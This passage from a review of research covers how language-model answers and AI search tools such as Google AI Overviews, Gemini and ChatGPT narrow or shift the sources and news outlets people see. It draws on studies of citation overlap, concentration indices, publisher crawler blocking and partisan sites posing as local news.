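Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace much of the similarity to the original training corpus. In two open model series, each model's responses were already very alike after instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example answers. Preference training made them only slightly more alike. The researchers then tuned a base Llama model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that covered none of the subjects they would test. The model still repeatedly used particular comparisons for most of those subjects, presumably because it had learned them from the corpus.

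Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had almost no effect, and 48% of the model's metaphors about time still used a river. The researchers had to repeat the sandwich example five to seven times before the model began using it. But in a preliminary check, how often a comparison appeared in the corpus did not by itself predict which one the model would favor, so frequency is an incomplete explanation.

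In the same two series, Qiu and colleagues also measured the distance between models, which fell from 0.252 after instruction tuning to 0.172 after preference training. Preference training therefore seems to do more to make different models alike than to make each one repetitive.

### The knowledge-collapse argument

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, argues that narrow answers could eventually shrink what a whole society knows. His argument rests on a simulation, which assumes that knowledge follows a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. It also assumes that AI supplies ideas from near the middle at a lower cost than traditional research. Each simulated person chooses between the two for personal benefit, but adds whatever they find to public knowledge. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent contributions, so society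 forgets rare ideas that nobody renews.

In Peterson's model, cheap AI draws people away from the tails of the distribution, where rare knowledge lies, and public knowledge narrows. In the default version, making AI-generated content 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. This figure applies to the simulation and is not a forecast. Real libraries and archives preserve old ideas much better than the model's store of 100 items. People who recognise the value of rare knowledge may also seek it out, which the model includes as a force against collapse.

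*Narrowing the Horizon*, a 2026 paper on shifts in the topics models emphasise, adds that similar output becomes a problem when a few systems supply much of what people read. Limited evidence suggests that answers also influence what people ask next. In the conversations that Yu and colleagues studied, a one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of an answer was associated with a small rise (0.50%) in the variety of the user's next message.

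Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to common knowledge, but good AI advice removes their reason to make the effort. Common knowledge can therefore decline even if all the advice is accurate and varied. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*, a 2026 appraisal of the model, takes the risk seriously but objects that the result depends on how much people cut back their effort, which the three researchers did not measure. It also disputes their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge of its own.

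Wright and colleagues' results support Peterson's premise that models offer a narrower range than the web. His argument also implies that the range should narrow over time, but in three of the four model families the range of claims had grown since 2023.

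## Google Search compared with its AI Overviews

Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims in models' answers, but the pages those answers draw on also matter. These are fairly easy to study on Google, which often shows an AI Overview and ordinary search results for the same query. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and compared the Overviews' sources with the links on the first page of results. They also sent each query to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, with web search turned on.

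Of these queries, 5,000 were a representative sample of real searches. The others included debate questions, requests for explanations from Reddit, searches for local services and Amazon product searches. The comparisons of sources use only the 7,439 queries for which all three systems gave sources.

### How much the sources overlap

The main measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number of different pages on the two lists together:

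J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If the search results and the Overview each list nine pages and have three in common, they list 15 different pages in total, so the score is 3/15, or 0.2. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. In this example, a third of the pages on each list also appear on the other, which is more overlap than a score of 0.2 may suggest.

The average score was 0.18 for Google Search and Overviews, 0.16 for Google Search and Gemini, and 0.11 for Overviews and Gemini. With nine pages on each list, 0.18 means slightly fewer than three pages in common and 0.11 means fewer than two. The lowest score, for Overviews and Gemini, is odd because Google builds Overviews with a Gemini model. Differences in list length don't explain the low scores, since all three systems averaged about nine sources. Random variation doesn't explain them either, because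 two Overviews for the same query, requested from the same type of device and the same city, scored 0.66.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and found that Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages among the top five search results. The Overviews also cited many other pages. Summed over all the questions, 6,412 pages appeared on both lists and 31,688 on at least one, for a Jaccard score of about 0.20. By this measure the two studies roughly agree, although this one compared Overviews with only the top five results and the other with the whole first page.

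Huang and colleagues reported a much higher overlap of 68%, but they compared the 100 websites that each system cited most across their 11,000 queries. Suppose Google Search lists a Wikipedia article for one question while the Overview cites a YouTube video, and they do the reverse for the next question. Their lists of most-cited sites would be identical, even though they never gave the same source for the same question. The comparison also counts two different pages on one site as a match and leaves out the thousands of sites that a system cites only occasionally. The two Google products therefore rely on many of the same large sites, but they may still choose different pages for a particular question. Even by this measure, GPT-4o-mini with web search overlapped much less with Google Search, at 25%.

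### When an Overview appears

AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of the real searches in Grossman and colleagues' sample. The rate was 94.6% for the Reddit requests for explanations. It was 17.4% for Amazon product names, but 92% for questions about the same kinds of product. Wording affected the rate even when the subject stayed the same. When the researchers reduced 1,000 real user questions to keywords, the rate fell from 86.2% to 76.5%.

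Google is more cautious about showing Overviews for fast-moving news. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received an Overview for 13.7% of them, and for 7.5% of those about politics. Grossman and colleagues found a rate of 8.1% for trending searches. They also found an error that supports this caution. Hours before Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to box, an Overview stated that Paul had won. Of the several pages it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account made that claim.

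Google can change its policy on Overviews without announcing it. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of Covid queries producing an Overview rose from 1% to 66%. Only half of the Covid Overviews displayed references, compared with 92% of those on other subjects, so a user who asked how the pandemic began might have received an answer with no sources to check. Aral and colleagues connect the change to an executive order in January 2025 that ended federal efforts against Covid misinformation. The timing fits, but Google was expanding Overviews on every subject at the time, and the study has no direct evidence of the company's reasons.

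Agnoli and colleagues received an AI Overview for 96.4% of their health questions, and about 9% of these Overviews cited no source. The share without a source was 17.6% for questions they classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies, and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Their questions averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search, so these rates may not apply to short searches such as "chest pain causes".

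### Which sites gain and lose

Grossman and colleagues used Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity, to compare the kinds of site each system used.

| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sources | 8.75 | 9.24 | 9.68 |
| Sources from the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First-listed sources from those sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
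| Similarity between two runs (Jaccard) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

AI Overviews used popular sites almost as often as Google Search did when every source in their lists was counted. The gap was much wider for the first source, which probably matters more because an Overview shows only three sources until the user asks for the rest.

The share of queries with Reddit among the sources was 27.9 percentage points lower in Overviews than in ordinary results, the largest drop. Facebook's share was 12.6 points lower and Wikipedia's was 12.2 points lower. YouTube, which Google owns, gained 17.1 points, and Google's own pages gained 2.7. Grossman and colleagues also ran a regression that compared sources within each query and controlled for the site's popularity and subject. They found that Overviews and Gemini were both significantly less likely than Google Search to use government sites and American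 university (.edu) sites.

Showing fewer popular sites does not necessarily lower quality, since anyone can post on popular sites such as Reddit and Facebook. The decline in official sources is more worrying. For queries about what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up, was known for, the share that returned congress.gov was 47 percentage points lower in Overviews than in ordinary results, and 52 points lower in Gemini. Overviews partly replaced it with the *New York Times*, the Associated Press and Politico. Gemini used Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok. Grokipedia's share was 13.2 points higher in Gemini than in ordinary results. A good news article may well explain what a politician is known for better than an official page listing their bills, but it is harder to argue that a chatbot-written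 encyclopedia does.

The sources differed less in credibility. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, had rated only about half of them. Of those, it gave medium or low credibility ratings to 10.6% in ordinary results for these political queries, 11.4% in Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini.

Xu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about Overviews. On a 0-to-1 score that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites, Overview sources averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for first-page links. But they counted every link on the first page, about 32 on average, and not just the usual ten results. Half of those links went to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, which supplied only 14.2% of the Overviews' citations. When they counted only the first three links, ordinary results scored slightly higher than Overviews, at 0.753 against 0.736. Whether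 Overviews offer higher-rated sources than ordinary results therefore depends on how far down the page a user would have read.

The health study also found that the ordinary results at the top of the page did better than Overviews. Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and less on academic and government sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. The pages they cited scored lower on four of six criteria, which include whether a page names a qualified author and discloses its funding. These criteria are signs of good practice, but a page can meet all of them and still be wrong.

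The studies disagree about how often Overviews link to small websites. Aral and colleagues, who collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries, found that Overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 most visited sites and less often to little-known ones. Grossman and colleagues found the reverse. The two teams used different popularity rankings, countries and dates, any of which could explain the conflict. Xu and colleagues' data are more recent and suggest that Overviews draw on a wider spread of sites. The five most-cited sites accounted for 20% of Overview citations, compared with 47% of first-page links, although here too the first page included many links to social media.

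### Publishers that block Google-Extended

Some of the missing publishers had opted out. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers what they may collect. A publisher can name Google-Extended in that file to tell Google not to use its pages to train future Gemini models or as sources for Gemini's answers.

Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, the *New York Times* and *Nature*, that Google Search and Overviews had each used for at least 20 queries but Gemini had never cited. All 21 block Google-Extended, and Gemini seems to comply with the block, so its narrower range of sources results partly from these publishers' own decision.

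Overviews were significantly less likely than ordinary results to cite sites that block Google-Extended, even after the regression allowed for popularity and subject. This result is harder to explain, because Google says in its documentation that the block affects neither a site's ranking in Search nor the use of its pages in Overviews. A publisher that relied on this description would not have expected the difference. The result doesn't prove that Google penalises these sites. Publishers that block Google-Extended may also be more likely to have paywalls, for example, which could make their pages harder for an Overview to use.

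Xu and colleagues note that, during their study, publishers could not keep a page out of Overviews without also affecting how it appeared in Search. A newspaper had to let Overviews use its work or risk losing readers from ordinary results. If many newspapers opt out, Overviews have to draw on the sources that remain, as happens with training corpora.

### Sources listed and sources used

A long list of sources doesn't show how much each one contributed. Huang and colleagues' Equal Coverage metric measures how uneven the contributions are by comparing scores for how well each cited page supports the answer.

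An Overview might cite an encyclopedia article scoring 0.60, a newspaper report scoring 0.45 and a Reddit thread scoring 0.15. The mean is 0.40, and the three scores differ from it by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.25, an average difference of about 0.17. This is close to the average for Overviews, 0.177, which was slightly higher than the average for GPT-4o-mini with search. Despite the measure's name, a higher value means less equal coverage.

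Social media and forums had the biggest gap. They made up 8.5% of the sites Overviews cited, but their pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the mean for their answers. Wikipedia pages scored 5.4 points above the mean, and pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below it. Someone who looked only at the list of links would therefore overestimate how much forum users had contributed.

The method may exaggerate this gap. It averages a page's score over all its blocks of text, so a forum thread with one useful comment and fifty irrelevant ones would score low even if the Overview had relied heavily on the useful comment. The result is still plausible, since Overviews may cite a thread to add an example to an answer based mainly on other pages. The score doesn't measure whether a cited page supports the particular sentence beside its link.

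Overviews also used fewer tentative words, which made up 1.0% of their text, a share 60% lower than in GPT-4o-mini's answers from memory. The share of words expressing certainty was about half that in GPT-4o-mini's answers, so Overviews used more of them for each tentative word. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of GPT-4o-mini with and without search, because the models come from different companies and Overviews have shorter sentences and a terser style. On history and education, Overviews hedged about as much as GPT-4o-mini did with search, but on technology they hedged much less.

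### Asking the same question again

Overviews also vary more than ordinary results when a user repeats a search. To measure this, Grossman and colleagues used rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top of two lists:

RBO = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*d*−1) × *A*_*d*

Here *A*_*d* is the share of items that the two lists have in common in their first *d* places, and *p* sets how quickly the weight declines. The researchers set *p* to 0.9, so each place counts 10% less than the one before. Like Jaccard similarity, the score runs from 0 to 1.

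Two runs of the same query scored 0.86 for ordinary results and 0.69 for Overviews. The researchers then made trivial changes to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. The score fell to 0.74 for ordinary results and 0.49 for Overviews. When the sources changed more, the text tended to change more too. Two people asking the same question in slightly different forms can therefore get noticeably different Overviews.

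An Overview's answer can change when the same question is asked again. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) tested Overviews and four other generative search systems on questions that called for a yes, a no or a mixed answer. They repeated each question after five minutes and again after a day, and between 11% and 17% of the Overviews switched between these kinds of answer. For example, when asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, an Overview correctly answered no, but five minutes later the answer was yes.

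Ordinary search results often disagree too. Kirsten and colleagues classified the top ten results for the same questions and found that all ten gave the same kind of answer for only 16% of the questions. But a user can see that ten pages disagree, whereas a user who reads one confident Overview can't tell that the next might give the opposite answer.

This matters more for questions of opinion. Grossman and colleagues sent 1,000 debate questions to the systems, and 33.4% of the Overviews opened by answering yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's responses. One or the other took a side on whether armies should use robots, whether governments should restrict meat to slow global warming and whether immigration law needs reform, among other subjects. The researchers classified only the opening, and some of these answers went on to present both sides, but people who read only the first line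 would see just one side of a political question.

### Evidence of wider sourcing

An AI Overview can use pages that few people would have reached through Google's search results. Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries on politics, science, shopping and other subjects, and collected Google's top 100 results for each. On average, 53% of the websites an Overview cited were not in the top ten, and 27% were not in the top 100. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the cited sites were missing from the first page of results. Of these, the sites they could score for credibility were slightly more credible than the rest.

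Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found the same pattern beyond Google. They sent 55,936 queries to six AI search systems, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, and to ordinary Google and Bing search. Of all the websites that appeared, 37% came up only in the AI systems. This is partly due to the study's design, because six AI systems had more chances to cite an unusual site than two search engines limited to their first pages of results.

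Zhang and colleagues also used the Gini index to measure how far a few sites dominated the citations. The index is 0 when every site receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a handful receive nearly all of them. Google scored 0.87 and Bing 0.89, while the AI systems ranged from 0.76 to 0.86. AI search therefore spread citations slightly more evenly, although concentration among news outlets needs separate study.

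These totals cover all the answers together, but each user sees one answer at a time. The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 links on a page of ordinary results. Grok gave no sources for 82% of the queries and Gemini gave none for 38%. AI search can therefore send the public as a whole to a wider range of sites while offering each person fewer. The wider range of sites was not clearly more credible. On a scale from −10 to 10, the AI systems averaged between 2.2 and 3.2, compared with 2.5 for Google and 4.4 for Bing.

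The generative systems used more unusual sources, but their answers were not broader. Kirsten and colleagues used software to identify the main concepts for each query across all the systems. On average, Google's first page covered 78% of them, and the generative systems covered 71% to 78%. For the queries on which the systems agreed least, many of them vague or incomplete, Google's ordinary results covered 67% and AI Overviews covered 55%. The comparison probably favours the generative systems, because the researchers counted only the titles and short extracts on Google's page, and a user who opened the links would have found more.

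### Baidu and Google in Chinese

Most of this research concerns Google and searches in English. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, extended it to Baidu. They translated 500 real English queries into Chinese and entered both versions into both search engines in June and July 2026. Google produced an overview for about 97% of the queries in each language. Baidu produced one for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones, so the researchers left its English answers out of the rest of the analysis.

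Baidu's overviews cited an average of 15 sources each, compared with 18.6 for Google's in Chinese. But many of Baidu's sources were its own services, including its encyclopedia, question-and-answer site and publishing platform. One web address supplied 27.1% of Baidu's citations, while the most-cited address in Google's Chinese overviews supplied 6.6%. The Gini index, which is higher when citations are more concentrated, was 0.895 for Baidu and 0.500 for Google in Chinese. Because the audit counted each Baidu service as a separate source, these figures understate how much the answers depended on Baidu.

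Google's preference for YouTube seems mild compared with Baidu's preference for its own platforms. Baidu is also subject to China's rules on generative AI, so using its own platforms may make it easier to control what its answers contain. The audit did not test this, and a wish to keep users on its own sites would explain the pattern just as well.

The sites that Baidu and Google cited in Chinese had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.032, and the similarity between Baidu in Chinese and Google in English was 0.008. These scores exaggerate the difference, because Baidu cited far fewer sites (443) than Google's Chinese overviews did (2,843). Even if those overviews had cited every Baidu site, the score would have been only 0.16 (443/2,843). They cited 103 of Baidu's 443 sites, almost a quarter.

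The answers themselves seemed much more alike. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, the typical pair of Chinese answers from Baidu and Google scored 0.813. Different sources can lead to the same answer, especially for everyday factual queries such as how long to steam artichokes. But the measure used embeddings, which can give a high score to two sentences that contradict each other, as Wright and colleagues showed. It also covered only roughly the first hundred words of each answer. Two overviews could therefore receive a high score even if one left out an important fact.

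The queries were translated from questions that English speakers had asked, and the researchers collected the results in Milan. People in China ask about other things and may see different pages. The audit is good evidence that a long list of sources can come largely from one company, but it offers little evidence of how Baidu handles politically sensitive subjects.

### Narrower, or just different?

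Low overlap with Google Search would be evidence of narrowing only if Google Search already gave users the right selection of sources, and other search engines give a very different one. Grossman and colleagues compared ordinary Google and Bing results for 100 queries and found a rank-biased overlap of 0.14, lower than the 0.23 between Google's own results and its Overviews. By this measure, switching from Google to Bing would change a user's sources more than reading an Overview does. Few people worried about that, partly because Bing's share of searches was small and partly because its users had chosen it, whereas Google places Overviews above its results by default.

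AI Overviews replace the sources people see more than they reduce their number. An Overview lists about as many pages as the first page of search results, but many come from sites the user would not otherwise have seen. Overviews draw more on YouTube and less on government sites and forums. Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. Seeing fewer Reddit threads may help someone asking about medication, but hurt someone who wants to know what living with a disease is like.

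The evidence for narrowing is stronger for the answer than for the list of links. Aral and colleagues found that the text of Overviews was less varied than the text of ordinary results in every category of query they tested. The difference remained after they paraphrased a sample of both to remove differences in style. Part of the reason may be that a single answer has less room for disagreement than ten results, which Kirsten and colleagues found rarely all agree. Chatbots that cite only three or four pages are narrower in both their answers and their links.

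## Which news outlets chatbots cite

A system can link to many kinds of site and still depend on a handful of news outlets. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined news citations separately, using data from a website where people put a question to two AI search models and vote for the better answer. Between March and May 2025, users held 24,069 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets.

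| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share going to the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets, among those with a rating | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, while the BBC, the outlet Perplexity's models cited most, received only 3.2% of theirs. Perplexity still has a higher Gini index, a measure of inequality, than Google because its models cited many outlets only once or twice. The share of citations going to the top 20 outlets is therefore a better measure of how much users depend on a few outlets.

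More than 70% of each company's news citations went to centrist outlets, so Yang's description of the political pattern as a pronounced liberal bias is rather too strong. The scores also describe an outlet's audience, not its reporting, because they depend on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter. By this measure, the Russian business site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina count as left-leaning. The near-absence of right-leaning outlets is harder to dismiss, although Yang notes that audits of ordinary search engines also found a leftward tilt.

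Yang then tested whether users preferred answers with better sources, using 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user chose a winner. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ *β*ₖ(*x*ₖᴬ − *x*ₖᴮ)))

Each *x*ₖ is a feature of an answer, such as its length or the share of its news citations that go to high-quality outlets, and *β*ₖ measures how strongly that feature influences the choice. Users chose longer answers more often. Neither the quality nor the political lean of the sources had a statistically significant effect. Nearly all the rated sources were of high quality, so users had little variation to react to. Still, a company that trained its models on votes like these would have little reason to improve its choice of sources.

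### One hundred British news queries

In a smaller test, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries on current affairs, entertainment and sport to four tools and analysed more than 2,500 links (IPPR, *Revealed*, 2026). Claude generated the queries, and the researchers ran them in October and November 2025 (Tobitt, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, 2026).

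| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Share of news links | Share of answers citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 58% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 53% |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |

The BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet, did not appear in the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini. ChatGPT cited the Telegraph in 4% of its answers, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. The figures for rarely cited outlets are uncertain because IPPR ran only 100 queries. For example, its headline that ChatGPT draws more on GB News than on the BBC is based on about three answers. Google produced an Overview for only 61 of the queries, and IPPR warns that a tool's sources can change overnight.

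### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Competition regulators measure how far a few companies dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They take each company's market share as a percentage, square it and add up the results:

HHI = Σ *s*ᵢ²

If three news outlets receive 50%, 30% and 20% of a chatbot's citations, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. It would be 10,000 if one outlet received every citation and 100 if a hundred outlets received equal shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives an effective number of outlets, about 2.6 in the first example. This resembles the effective number of claims that Wright and colleagues used, but squaring the shares gives more weight to the largest ones. In the IPPR test, the BBC's 41% of the news links in AI Overviews adds 1,681 points to the index.

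In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, Nielsen calculated the index for each of the four tools from the shares of its ten most-cited outlets. He compared the results with British data from 2017 on television viewing, newspaper circulation, and news that people reached directly or through search, news aggregators and social media. All four AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these. Going directly to a news site was the most concentrated online route in 2017, while search spread attention more widely.

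Nielsen points out that the figures are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what real people visited, while the AI figures count links in answers to invented queries. A cited outlet may also receive no visits.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares the concentration of AI citations and web visits among news outlets in each of 76 countries. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) and divides the HHI for citations by the HHI for visits to the same outlets, using recent traffic estimates. A ratio above 1 means that citations are more concentrated than visits. The median ratio was 1.23 for Grok, 1.35 for ChatGPT, 1.57 for AI Overviews, 1.60 for Copilot and 2.08 for Gemini. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 countries.

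Some of this excess may be unavoidable because an AI answer has room for only a few sources. The main data also came from questions in English, weighted towards the United States, so someone who asks in Turkish about Turkish politics might well see a wider range of Turkish outlets than these figures suggest.

A smaller dataset included questions in other languages. When users asked in their country's own language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. This fits Waight and colleagues' finding that models favour some governments more when prompted in those countries' languages, and suggests that retrieval may add to the effect of training data. But Russia and China account for most of the difference. When Carragher compared state outlets' share of citations with their share of traffic country by country, the result was not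 statistically significant.

Carragher also estimated an extreme case in which all visits from search followed the citations in AI Overviews. Concentration of news ownership in the United States would rise by 33.3%, compared with 9.9% from Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. The study has no evidence that visits follow citations, so the estimate shows the possible scale of the effect and is not a forecast.

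### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Publishers cause part of this pattern by blocking AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains and found that restrictions on AI crawlers rose sharply within a single year. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets in September 2025 and found that 34.2% blocked GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training text for OpenAI. The rate was 55.4% among outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% among those it rated low.

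Blocking GPTBot does not necessarily keep an outlet out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI uses other crawlers for search and for fetching pages when a user asks a question, and a publisher can block or allow each one separately. News outlets blocked the crawler for user requests less often than GPTBot, so the 34.2% overstates how many have tried to stay out of answers.

Blocking probably explains why ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, including Google-Extended, which covers Gemini but not AI Overviews. But a robots.txt file is only a request, and Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* found that several chatbots seemed to ignore it. Perplexity cited the BBC heavily despite a block, and the BBC threatened to sue it in June 2025. Tobitt reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare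 accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt, but acknowledges working with outside crawling companies and says it has updated its agreements with them.

A chatbot that can't read an outlet's articles may still find the same facts elsewhere. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC articles published that day or shortly before. The researchers warn that relying on BBC articles favoured models whose companies have freer access to the BBC's site. OpenAI's GPT-5 still answered 85.0% of the questions correctly. Models with search turned off scored only 51% to 61%, so guessing and memory can't explain GPT-5's result. If the BBC's block kept GPT-5 from the original articles, as seems to have happened to ChatGPT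 in the IPPR test, it must have found most of the facts in other outlets. Facts from an investigation that no other outlet has repeated would be harder to find.

Blocking doesn't explain the scarcity of right-leaning sources either. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4.1% of right-leaning outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 58.0% of neutral ones. If crawler access alone determined which outlets a chatbot cited, right-leaning outlets would have an advantage. Some other factor must outweigh this advantage, perhaps how search engines rank these outlets or how often other sites link to them.

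### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Some publishers sell AI companies access to their work. OpenAI pays the Guardian to use short summaries and extracts of its work in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT cited the Guardian more than any other outlet in the IPPR test. However, Gemini also cited the Guardian most, and Google is not part of this deal.

Yang's data offer further circumstantial evidence that a deal with a chatbot's developer may make a citation more likely. The *Financial Times*, Axios and *Time* ranked third, fourth and fifth among OpenAI's news sources, and OpenAI had announced deals with all three before the study period. None was in the top 20 for Google or Perplexity. *Le Monde*, which admits OpenAI's crawlers but blocks other companies', was also in the top 20 for OpenAI alone. But the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Bild* have the same arrangement and did not make OpenAI's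 top 20, so a deal does not guarantee a citation. According to Columbia Journalism Review, it also does not guarantee that the chatbot will quote the publisher correctly.

A lawsuit could lead an AI company to avoid citing the publisher suing it. The *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI, ranked fifth among the news outlets Perplexity cited but was missing from the top 20 for both OpenAI and Google. The newspaper also blocks AI crawlers, so its absence can't be attributed to the lawsuit.

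IPPR worries that paid deals will shut out small and local publishers, which AI companies have less reason to approach. It wants collective licensing and labels showing where AI news answers come from. In January 2026, Britain's competition regulator proposed that publishers should be able to opt out of AI Overviews without harming their position in Google Search. It put off for 12 months deciding whether to act on payment terms.

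### The search index behind each tool

An outlet that ranks low in a tool's search index has little chance of being cited. Yang found that models from the same company cited very similar news outlets, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.99, compared with 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different companies. The index is a likely cause of this similarity, because models from one company probably share a search system even when they differ in size and settings. But they also share training data and licensing deals, and Yang acknowledges that the study can't separate these influences.

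Suzgun and colleagues found that more than 70% of the models' errors occurred because the models retrieved the wrong source or nothing relevant. For questions in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Their accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

The high ratings in Yang's data cover established outlets and mostly non-political questions. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of chatbots' answers about elections. It chose 12 partisan websites made to look like independent local news, six on the left and six on the right, and wrote questions about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from a Politico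 article by two NewsGuard analysts.

Seven chatbots gave 168 answers, and 48.2% of these cited at least one partisan site. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so these figures represent 7 and 17 answers. In 7.7% of all answers, the text cited only partisan sites, although a list at the end included other kinds of sources. Only one answer told the user that a cited site was partisan. Left-leaning sites appeared three times as often as right-leaning ones, which the analysts think may be because the left-leaning sites published more.

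NewsGuard wrote its audit questions about subjects the sites had covered, which made the chatbots unusually likely to find those sites. The audit therefore doesn't show that nearly half of all election answers cite them. It also counted citations rather than false statements. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that the company sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

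NPR, the American public radio network, found the same problem in ChatGPT a month later. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reports how ChatGPT answered a question about which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. It put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a supposed local news site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. The Beacon was one of ten sites, each promoting one Democrat in a close race for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not establish who ran the sites. Huo also reports that Google's products did not promote them, so a search system can evidently keep such sites out.

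### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

Chatbots did much better in an earlier test by NPR and NewsGuard, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

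The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that 12 of 180 chatbot responses (7%) and 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%) failed completely. A chatbot response failed if nothing in it challenged the story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story. The chatbots did better even though this standard was lenient for search engines, since a page with one good link among several bad ones passed.

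The remaining chatbot answers, a little under a fifth, were muddled. One Meta AI answer, for example, attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation.

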